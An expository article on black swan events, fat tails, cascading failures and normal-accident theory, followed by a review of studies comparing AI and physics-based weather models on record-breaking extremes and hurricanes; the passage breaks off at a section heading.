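# Black swan events, AI models and cascading failures in automated systems

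## Basic ideas about rare events, forecasts and cascades

A black swan is an event that lies outside what past experience led people to expect, has very large effects, and seems explicable only afterwards. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term in a 2007 book, and people have since applied it to market crashes, wars and failures of artificial intelligence. AI models are weak at handling such events because most of them learn from records of the past, which may contain no example of the event. A weather model, for instance, learns from decades of weather, a house-price model from old sales, and a language model from existing text.

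Automation also brings the danger of what engineers call a cascade, in which one failure causes others, which cause more in turn. When machines use one another's output, a fault can spread faster than people can intervene. Forecasting errors and cascades can occur separately. A model can be badly wrong about a storm without setting off a cascade, and cascades can also happen in software that contains no learned model.

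### Black swans, gray swans and edge cases

*Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) sets three conditions for a black swan event. The event is an outlier, since "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". Its impact is extreme. After it happens, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable. The name comes from the Old World belief that all swans were white, which millions of sightings supported until one black swan in Australia disproved it.

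Whether an event counts as a black swan depends on who is forecasting. In a later edition of the same prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb rejects the idea of an "objective" black swan. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. His technical book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), gives the example of a turkey's slaughter, which is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. With AI, there are at least two forecasters to consider, the model and the people using it. A hurricane of unprecedented strength may be unlike anything in a model's training data even though the meteorologists using the model all know that such hurricanes can form.

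Three neighbouring terms cover most of what goes wrong in practice.

A gray swan is an event known to be possible but so rare that the available records contain no example of it. Storms missing from a weather model's training data are the standard example. Taleb uses the term more loosely. The glossary of his 2007 book lists earthquakes and stock market crashes as gray swans because people can take them partly into account but cannot calculate them precisely.

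An edge case is a rare situation, often an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, that nobody built or trained the system to handle. An example is a lorry with a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its back doors.

Distribution shift is a change in the world after which new data no longer follow the pattern of a model's training data. It can happen without any extreme event. For example, if a tax reform changes how people buy houses, every sale after the reform may differ slightly from the sales before it. Data that differ from a model's training data are called "out of distribution", whether they come from a shift or from a single highly unusual case.

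Most documented AI failures are gray swans or edge cases rather than black swans as Taleb defines them, because somebody knew, or could have worked out, that they might happen. The distinction affects blame because a developer can test a model on a foreseeable event, such as a simulated hurricane, but not on an event that nobody can imagine.

### What training on average error does to rare cases

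Training a predictive model means adjusting its internal numbers step by step until its errors on the training examples are small on average. For a model that predicts a quantity, the usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, averaged over all examples.

Suppose a model forecasts wind speed and is typically off by 2 metres per second, which gives an average squared error of 4. The training data hold a million cases, and one of them is a violent storm whose wind the model underestimates by 40 metres per second. The squared error for the storm is 1,600, but it raises the average only from 4 to about 4.0016, or by 0.04%. Reducing the squared error on ordinary days by 0.05% therefore lowers the average more than forecasting the storm perfectly would. If the data contain no such storm, training does not directly correct how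 the model forecasts one.

When the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes, the single forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean of those outcomes. If a certain pressure pattern brings winds of 20 metres per second 99 times out of 100 and winds of 70 once, the best forecast by this measure is 20.5, which matches neither outcome. A model that produces this forecast has met its training objective but is useless for warning of the storm.

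Still, a model will not necessarily fail on rare events. Developers can give rare cases extra weight, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones. A model may also learn a general relation from ordinary cases that still holds in extreme ones, just as someone who has only driven at 50 kilometres an hour can guess that stopping from 150 takes longer. Researchers have to test how far a given model extrapolates in this way, and the results differ from field to field.

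A generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, learns a probability distribution over possible texts or images and produces output by sampling from it. Training usually raises, directly or indirectly, the probability that the model gives to the training examples. A language model is trained to maximise the average logarithm of that probability. Rare cases carry little weight here too. Suppose a kind of example makes up one millionth of the data and the model gives it a probability of one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low. The natural logarithm of a thousand is about 6.9, and one millionth of that is about 0.000007, so the error barely changes the average.

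Sampling also loses rare cases. Even a perfect generative model has only about a 1% chance of producing a one-in-a-million case in 10,000 samples. Anyone who treats those samples as a picture of the world will usually miss the rare case.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Many forecasts are probabilities, and no single outcome can show a probability to be right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the 30% could still have been correct or incorrect. A large set of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the forecasts are well calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

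The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

The Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose an event happens on one day in 1,000. One forecaster gives it a probability of 0.1% every day and scores 0.000999. Another says every day that it is impossible and scores 0.001. The scores differ by only one millionth, although the second forecaster has ruled out something that happens about once every three years. A logarithmic score would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty the first day the event occurred.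 The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated despite having no idea which day the event will happen, so calibration alone is a weak test of forecasting skill.

Taleb's more basic complaint, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, is that calibration is an academic exercise outside simple yes-or-no bets, because people gain and lose money, or their lives, rather than probability points. He describes a trader who thinks a market is more likely to rise than to fall but bets on a fall anyway. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a bet on a rise has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. It loses 1.1 on average, so someone who keeps making that bet will go broke despite being right nine times out of ten.

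The complaint is correct when the harm depends on the size of the event, as with floods or market losses. A forecaster then needs to give the whole range of outcomes with their probabilities. The complaint has less force for a question such as "will this valve fail today?", where the harm from a failure is roughly known but its probability is not.

### How little a clean record proves

If a failure has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, limits how much operators can conclude when they argue, as they often do, that a system is safe because it has never failed. If the failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5%, which is found by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking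 logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule of three to surgeons who claimed no deaths in their series of operations, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. Under the rule, a surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations may still have a death rate as high as 1%. Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

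For very rare failures, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. The trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports one of its results, that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. This matches the rule of three, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.

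The rule gives an upper bound, which people tend to treat as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have not yet occurred in the data, warns that such bounds can mislead when used in further calculations, and recommends using everything else known about the problem. For a surgeon with no deaths in 10 operations, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, but nobody who knew anything about the operation would plan as if that were her death rate. The drug-safety paper reports that the rule can also make some unobserved side effects seem more frequent than they are.

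The calculation also assumes unchanging conditions, which is a worse problem and works in the other direction. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, concedes that this assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation, arguing that if there is too little evidence even when every mile counts as fully relevant, there is certainly too little when roads and software keep changing. Using the rule this way, as a check on overconfident claims, seems fair.

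Edge cases are also hard to cover with data because conditions can combine in so many ways. If a situation is described by 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, it is raining, the road is wet or a cyclist is present, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. A data set with a million records can cover at most 0.1% of these, and real data sets of that size cover far less because common situations recur.

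Many of the other 99.9% of combinations never occur, and a model can often handle others that are missing from its training data. For example, if rain lengthens the braking distance and darkness shortens the view, a model that has learned both effects can often handle a dark, rainy night. The trouble comes from conditions that interact, so that the combination requires a response that neither condition requires alone. With a billion combinations, nobody can list the interacting ones in advance, and the data will not contain most of them.

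Calculations that assume independent failures underestimate risk most badly when applied to safeguards. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. That is about once in 2.7 million years.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a fault in a common power supply. The fault occurs one day in 1,000 and disables each safeguard with probability 0.5. Each safeguard still fails about one day in 1,000, so anyone who inspects them one at a time will notice no difference. But on a day when the fault occurs, all three fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The daily probability of a joint failure is therefore 0.125 × 1/1,000, or 1.25 in 10,000. That is about once every 22 years (8,000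 days), 125,000 times as often as if the failures were independent.

Ten years of operation would probably not reveal the difference, because at one joint failure per 8,000 days, the chance of seeing none in a decade is about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to AI models that check one another's work. If they learned from much the same data, their errors are likely to be correlated, meaning they tend to occur together, and a second opinion from such a model is much less useful than it seems.

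### Thin and fat tails

The size of a rare event matters as well as its frequency. The tail of a probability distribution is the part that contains the rare, extreme outcomes. In a thin-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes become improbable so quickly that no single observation can change the total much, whereas in a fat-tailed distribution a single observation can make up most of the total.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* compares height with wealth. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unusual, the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall. If two people picked at random have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is something like $35,999,000 and $1,000, rather than $18 million each.

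The bell curve describes heights fairly well. Under this curve, the probability of exceeding the average by more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) is 0.00135, so the probability of doing it twice in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The probability of exceeding the average once by more than six standard deviations is about one in a billion. Two large deviations are therefore about 1,800 times as likely as a single one of double the size. With fat tails, the single larger deviation is more likely than the two smaller ones.

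Fat tails change how much can be learned from data. Taleb calculates that 30 observations are enough to estimate the average of a bell curve to a certain precision. The same precision takes about 100 billion observations for a distribution that follows the "80/20 rule", in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. The number needed depends very strongly on how fat the tail is. Taleb's table gives 567 observations for a tail exponent of 1.5 and 574,634 for one of 1.25, where a lower exponent means a fatter tail. An analyst who knows only that a distribution is fat-tailed therefore can't judge whether the data fall slightly short or are hopelessly inadequate.

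Fat tails also make a record look calm. In a bell curve, 68% of observations fall within one standard deviation of the average. Taleb puts the share at between 75% and 95% for tails roughly as fat as those in financial markets. Most days are therefore quieter than a bell curve would suggest, and a model trained mostly on those days learns to predict small changes. Taleb gives the example of a levee built to withstand the worst flood on record. Its builder has in effect assigned zero probability to a worse flood, even though the record flood was itself worse than every flood before it.

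*On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions* (2012), a mathematical paper with an application to financial data, explains how to interpret an average that falls far from a theory's prediction. If the tails are thin, it is sensible to conclude that all the observations come from a different distribution than the theory assumed. If the tails are fat, a single observation probably explains the whole discrepancy, and the rest are as expected. Similarly, a period of very high average error in a forecasting model may mean that the world has changed, or that one extreme day occurred in an unchanged world, and the two cases need quite different fixes.

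Telling which case applies can be hard. Taleb's *Glossary* describes a circular problem: an analyst needs data to identify the distribution, but needs to know the distribution to judge how much data is enough. This makes him deeply suspicious of risk models in general. A less sweeping conclusion is possible, because people often know something about a quantity from sources other than the recorded data. Physiology rules out a four-metre human being, whatever the sample size, but no comparable limit holds for a fortune or a market loss.

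### Cascades and the branching number

The central quantity in a cascade is the branching number R, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections.

Start with one failure. On average it causes R others. Each of those causes R more, which makes R² in the next round, then R³, and so on. The expected total is

T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

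Multiplying the series T = 1 + R + R² + … by R gives the same series without its first term, so T − RT = 1 and T = 1/(1 − R), provided R is below 1.

At R = 0.5, the expected total is 2 failures, including the first. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. The increase from 0.9 to 0.99 is only 10%, but it multiplies the expected total by ten, so a system can gradually become dangerous through changes that each look trivial.

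When the expected total is 100 failures, most cascades are much smaller, and a few very large ones raise the average. If the number of direct consequences varies at random in the simplest way (a Poisson distribution), then at R = 0.99 the first failure causes no others in 37% of cases. A log of small incidents is therefore a poor guide to a very large one, for the same reason that a record of ordinary floods is a poor guide to an extreme flood.

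At R = 1 the series no longer has a finite sum. Individual cascades still die out eventually, as long as the number of consequences varies from failure to failure, but their sizes now have a fat tail. The chance of a cascade bigger than n falls only about as fast as one over the square root of n, so cascades a hundred times bigger are only about ten times rarer. When R is above 1, there is a real chance that a cascade never dies out by itself. It then continues until nothing is left to break or someone shuts the system down.

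The formula treats R as fixed, but in real systems it seldom is. When a server fails and its work moves to the remaining servers, each of them comes closer to its limit, so R rises as the cascade proceeds. The formula also assumes that failures spread one link at a time, but one shared component can take down thousands of parts at once. This happened in the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, when a single faulty file reached machines across the company's network.

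### Normal accidents and the reply to them

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of why R is high in some systems and low in others. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) sets out his argument and the debate that followed.

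Perrow pointed to two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that there is no time or slack to stop a fault from spreading between parts. When a system has both, a small local failure has effects that nobody expected, and they spread before anyone understands them. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and in that sense normal, even when the systems involve no learned models or computers.

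He also doubted that extra safeguards would help, because each one adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. Leveson and colleagues agree with him on this point. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose rocket joints had a primary and a backup O-ring (a rubber seal). The primary ring's failure caused the backup to fail too. Having a backup had also convinced the people in charge that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather even if the primary ring failed.

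The reply came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. They looked at air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where the work is dangerous and fast but accidents are very rare. *Chapter 1 for Organizing for Reliability* gives a first-hand account of the puzzle that drew the group in. People ordinarily learn by trial and error, but some organisations may not survive their first error. The researchers credited the good safety record to technical expertise, a high priority on safety, close attention to small problems, and a readiness to let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

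This finding is encouraging, but the study covered only organisations with excellent records, so it does not show how many others had the same habits and still suffered a disaster.

Leveson and colleagues, who approach the question mainly from engineering, criticize both camps. Perrow's chart of industries puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, although commercial flying has a remarkably low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining sits low on the chart despite its terrible accident record. Perrow admitted that he may have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

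They object that the other side's main examples are not tightly coupled in the first place. They argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can be corrected before it does harm. The aircraft carriers also had slack, since the researchers observed them in peacetime, when a flight could usually wait or divert.

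This seems the most useful position of the three, because it treats coupling as a design decision. If the branching number R is 0.99 and operators have enough time to catch half of the faults before they pass on, R drops to 0.495 and the expected total falls from 100 failures to about 2. Loose coupling gives operators that time, but Leveson and colleagues note that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, sometimes too inefficient for the system to do its job, and that engineers therefore give up some of the slack.

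## AI weather models and record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a good field for testing how far a learned model can extrapolate, because each forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days and compared with the forecast of a physics-based model. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of air motion, heat and moisture forward from the current state. The equations apply to a storm of any strength, whether or not one like it has occurred.

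An AI weather model uses a neural network, rather than a physics simulation, to predict the state of the global atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead from its state at one moment. The model then feeds each prediction back in as input to forecast the following days. Most of these networks are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics model. Once trained, they run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models, and the best are more accurate on average for forecasts up to ten days ahead.

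The training data usually begin in 1979. A kind of storm that occurs once a century has about a 69% chance of not appearing in 37 years of data.

### Hiding the strong storms from a model

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans on purpose. They took FourCastNet, an AI weather model from the chip maker NVIDIA, and trained it from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

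- **All data.** The complete set.
- **No strong storms.** The researchers removed every snapshot in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this took out roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data.
- **Random removal.** This set was just as small, but the researchers chose the missing snapshots at random and kept all the strong storms. It served to check whether having less data was itself a problem.
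- **No strong storms in the Western Pacific.** Strong storms elsewhere stayed in.
- **No strong storms in the North Atlantic.** Again, strong storms elsewhere stayed in.

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The researchers trained five models on each training set, 25 in all, and each took about a week to train on four high-end processors. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm, each from a slightly different version of the initial weather, so each training set had 255 forecasts per storm.

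In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. The models trained on all data and on the randomly reduced data were about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5 strength, which the researchers defined as a pressure below 970 hectopascals. All 255 forecasts from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with the pressure above 980 hectopascals for the whole five days. Meteorologists often treat such agreement between forecasts as a sign of confidence, but a forecaster relying on these would have wrongly expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

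The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began while the cyclone was still weak, the models trained without strong storms did reasonably well for about a day, until the pressure neared 988 hPa and the predicted cyclone almost stopped strengthening. When the cyclone was already strong at the start, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the range in their training data.

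These models were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather. They also did as well on Category 1 and 2 cyclones and on the paths of the Category 5 storms, since those paths depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. A buyer comparing the usual average scores would have had no reason to prefer one model over another.

The models' training data included pressures far below 988 hectopascals, because deep lows are common outside the tropics, but those examples were of little use for predicting tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from warm, rising, moist air, while storms at higher latitudes draw theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses, so the relation between pressure and wind is different.

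Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Models whose training data lacked strong storms from only one basin forecast strengthening for every test storm in that basin, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the models trained on all the data. This surprised the researchers because the input data implicitly contain location, so a model could have tied what it learned about cyclones to particular places.

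One popular remedy is to build physical laws into the training. Sun and colleagues checked a law that real cyclones follow closely, the balance between the pressure pulling air inwards and the effects of rotation pushing it outwards. FourCastNet violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, whether or not it had trained on strong storms. The models that forecast Category 5 cyclones fairly well followed it no more closely than the ones that failed. Enforcing this law might therefore do little to improve forecasts of gray swans.

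The experiment covers one model, FourCastNet, and one kind of weather. FourCastNet is older than the leading systems, and the researchers chose it partly because it takes little computing power to train. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Records that really fell

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines how existing models handled real record-breaking weather. It compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, which many regard as the best of its kind.

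They defined records separately for each calendar month in each of 244,450 grid cells on land outside Antarctica. The January heat record for a cell, for example, was the highest January temperature there in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any higher January reading in the test year counted as a record, so a mild winter day could set a heat record. Cold and wind records worked the same way. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With two readings a day, there were about 179 million readings across all cells, and roughly one in 1,100 was a heat record. The number of separate weather events is far smaller, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

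Across all the weather of 2020, the AI models mostly beat HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models forecast too few records, and those they did forecast tended to be too mild.

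The AI models underpredicted temperatures above the old maximum, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the predictions had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES had a much weaker tendency to do this. Zhang and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

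The AI models also tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data, so comparing one model with another is a limited check on their forecasts.

To address likely objections, the researchers repeated the comparison for 2018 and found the same pattern. The main test had checked the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the actual weather and the starting point for HRES forecasts. The researchers therefore also checked HRES and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for daily use against the HRES analysis, and HRES still performed better. Three papers from October 2026 dispute what the result means, and two of them find that AI models perform better.

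### The forecaster's dilemma

The main objection is that grading forecasts only on days when something extreme happened rewards forecasters who exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose the heat record somewhere is 40°C, and a certain weather pattern then occurs on ten days. The temperature reaches 36°C on nine of them and 42°C on the other, and nobody could have told the days apart in advance. A sober forecaster predicts the average, 36.6°C, every time, and an alarmist predicts 42°C every time.

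On the record day, the alarmist is exactly right and the sober forecaster is off by 5.4 degrees, so anyone who grades only that day will choose the alarmist. But the alarmist also gave false alarms on the other nine days. Over all ten days, the average squared error is 32.4 for the alarmist and 3.24 for the sober forecaster.

GraphCast and similar models tend to understate extremes because training on squared error pushes a single-valued forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, including any extremes.

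In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that even a perfect forecast of the average will fall short on days picked because they turned out extreme, and that the shortfall grows as the days get more extreme. If the correct average forecast for a group of days is 38°C, and actual temperatures follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, days that break the 40°C record will on average be 3.1 degrees hotter than forecast. The average shortfall is 4.7 degrees for days that break the record by at least 2 degrees, and 6.6 degrees for days that break it by at least 4. These shortfalls are close to the straight line in the results of Zhang and colleagues, even though the forecast has no fault.

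So the growing shortfall doesn't prove that AI models have a ceiling. But averaging cannot fully explain why HRES did better. If one run of a physics-based model were a random draw from the same bell curve, the draws would still average 38°C on the record-breaking days, because a random draw carries no information about which days will break the record. The draws would fall short by as much as the average forecast, on average, and their scatter would make the squared error larger. HRES must have had some other advantage on the records. It may have contained better information or forecast extremes too often, or the choice of reference data may have favoured it.

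### Misses and false alarms

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) help to sort out these possibilities in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhongwei Zhang was also the lead author of the April paper. The team compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the records of 2022, and checked every model against the same data. The table gives the counts for three of the four models at lead times of one to ten days.

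| Record | Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
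| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES forecast about three heat records for every two that occurred, which would help it on any test restricted to record days. For wind, it forecast almost exactly the right number of records and still caught 38% of those that occurred, compared with 10% or less for the AI models. Over-forecasting therefore doesn't explain its advantage on wind records.

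The models' ranking depended on how Biegert and colleagues scored them. When they counted errors only on observed records, HRES generally came first, as in the April paper. They then used a threshold-weighted squared error, which focuses on values beyond the record but also counts false alarms. By this measure, HRES was considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times.

That score is also skewed, because it penalises false alarms more heavily than missed records. If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 39°C on a day that reaches 41°C is penalised 1 point, while a forecast of 41°C on a day that reaches 39°C is penalised 3. A city that would rather open its cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a deadly heatwave has the opposite priorities.

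When the researchers statistically corrected each model's forecasts before scoring them, the scores of HRES and the better AI models were much closer. All of these models seem to contain roughly the same information about coming extremes, and they differ mainly in how extreme a forecast they make from it. A weather service could in principle correct for that difference. However, the researchers fitted their corrections to the same data they used for scoring, so the scores show potential rather than proven performance.

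### Forecasts that give a range

A fairer comparison of the two methods uses probabilities. Weather services estimate these with an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 5 of 50 forecasts break the record, the ensemble gives it a 10% chance. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, and their developers train them to match the whole range of outcomes instead of the average. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that such models would probably have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same history.

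Testing this requires a score that focuses on extremes without rewarding exaggeration. The Brier score does this for whether the record is broken, if it is calculated over all days. To include the margin by which the record is broken, Van Velthoven and colleagues used a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for ensembles. For every temperature above the record, it compares the forecast probability of staying below that temperature with what happened, squares the difference, and adds up the results. Lower scores are better, and how a forecast distributes probability among temperatures below the record has no effect.

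In one of the paper's examples, the record is 40°C and the forecast is centred on 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. Lower scores are better. If the day reaches 43°C, the forecast scores about 1.45. If it reaches only 38°C, the forecast scores about 0.60 because of its false alarm. A rival forecast that rules out anything above 40°C scores 3 on the hot day and 0 on the cool one. If those are the only two outcomes, the bolder forecast has the better average score only if the hot day comes more than about 28% of the time. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probabilities, so neither boldness nor caution is an advantage in itself.

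Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 2022 weather over land. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better for heat records and 34% to 41% better for cold records. Their advantage shrank in longer-range forecasts, to between 2% and 10% for heat records at ten days. For wind, three of the four scored 16% to 19% better at two days, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse.

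They then moved the threshold increasingly far past the old record, measuring the distance in standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. For heat, the AI advantage grew, reaching 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. For wind, the advantage shrank, and at the same distance only one of the four AI ensembles still beat the physics-based one in ten-day forecasts.

The AI ensembles' growing lead on heat is limited evidence of better forecasting, because only 28 readings in the whole year went that far past a heat record, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Much of the lead also came from days without such a record, when the AI ensembles raised fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble gave these extreme heat records about eight times as much probability as their actual frequency justified. On the few days when such a record did fall, the full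 forecast from WeatherNext 2, a leading AI ensemble, was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The cold results are stronger evidence because all four AI ensembles also did better on the extreme days themselves.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) studied only heat and found a clearer advantage for AI models. Three days ahead, two AI ensembles improved the Brier score for records by 21% and 24% over the same physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. On 19 July 2022, when London passed its old record, the temperature was above all the physics-based forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles had given substantial probability to temperatures close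 to the one observed.

Weather services usually apply a statistical correction to a raw ensemble before using it. After a standard correction, the physics-based ensemble completely missed the same share of records as the AI ensembles, but its Brier score was still worse.

### Which weather counts as the truth

All these comparisons need a dataset of the actual weather, and the available datasets differ, especially on extremes. Wessel and colleagues report that, for 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 readings that broke heat records and the HRES analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two differ most over mountains, which HRES represents in finer detail.

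The choice of reference dataset can change which model scores best, evidently because AI models learn the quirks of their training data along with the weather. The two AI ensembles in the study had their final training on the HRES analysis, and they clearly scored best when the researchers used it as the reference. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble was better on records at some lead times. An AI ensemble trained only on ERA5 scored best when ERA5 was the reference and worst when the HRES analysis was.

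Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same problem when they re-examined the 2020 forecasts behind the April paper. On heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but larger errors when the reference was the HRES analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had the smaller errors whichever reference they used.

Thermometer readings are a better test, though an imperfect one, since both reference data sets also draw on them. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles again did better on heat records, with Brier scores 7% to 19% better. Both kinds of ensemble did much worse against the stations than against the gridded data. About half of the station records were above even the AI ensembles' highest forecast.

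In their October papers, Wessel and colleagues conclude that the physics-based ensemble gives heat records too little probability, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues find that it gives the most extreme records far too much. Both may be correct, because the two studies used different reference data, grids and thresholds.

### What remains of the earlier claims

The April 2026 finding that physics-based models do better on record-breaking weather now looks too broad. For heat and cold, the result depends on the score and the reference data, and AI ensembles mostly do better. The finding is better supported for wind. The three single-valued AI models in the comparison by Biegert and colleagues missed at least nine in ten wind records, and AI ensembles lose much of their advantage as wind records become more extreme.

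The objections hardly apply to the 2025 experiment with FourCastNet, which compared copies of one model. The copies had the same training objective and were tested on the same storms against the same reference data, so averaging and the choice of test days affected them all alike. Their results still differed enormously depending on whether their training data included strong storms.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. A local record is new only for one place in one month. A temperature of 40°C broke records in London, but the training data for a global model include many days that hot elsewhere. Sun and colleagues removed every comparable storm on Earth from the training data. When they removed only the storms from one ocean, the models recovered much of their skill.

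Dubai's rainfall in 2024 had no precedent there, yet GraphCast predicted it well, according to one study. Zhang and colleagues cite that study as a sign that models can handle a new event if it resembles past extremes in other regions. In a later article for mathematicians, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that other AI models can also forecast extreme rain that is unheard of in one region but common in another.

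The remaining worry is an event unlike any in the training data, such as a cyclone stronger than any since 1979. None of the October papers repeats the removal experiment with an AI ensemble, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation and do not settle the question for cyclones and extreme rain. An ensemble trained without strong storms might still give a small probability of a Category 5 cyclone, or all of its forecasts might stop near the same intensity, below Category 5. Until someone tests this, it seems wise to follow the advice of Zhang and colleagues and keep running physics-based models alongside the AI ones.

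### Making extremes to learn from

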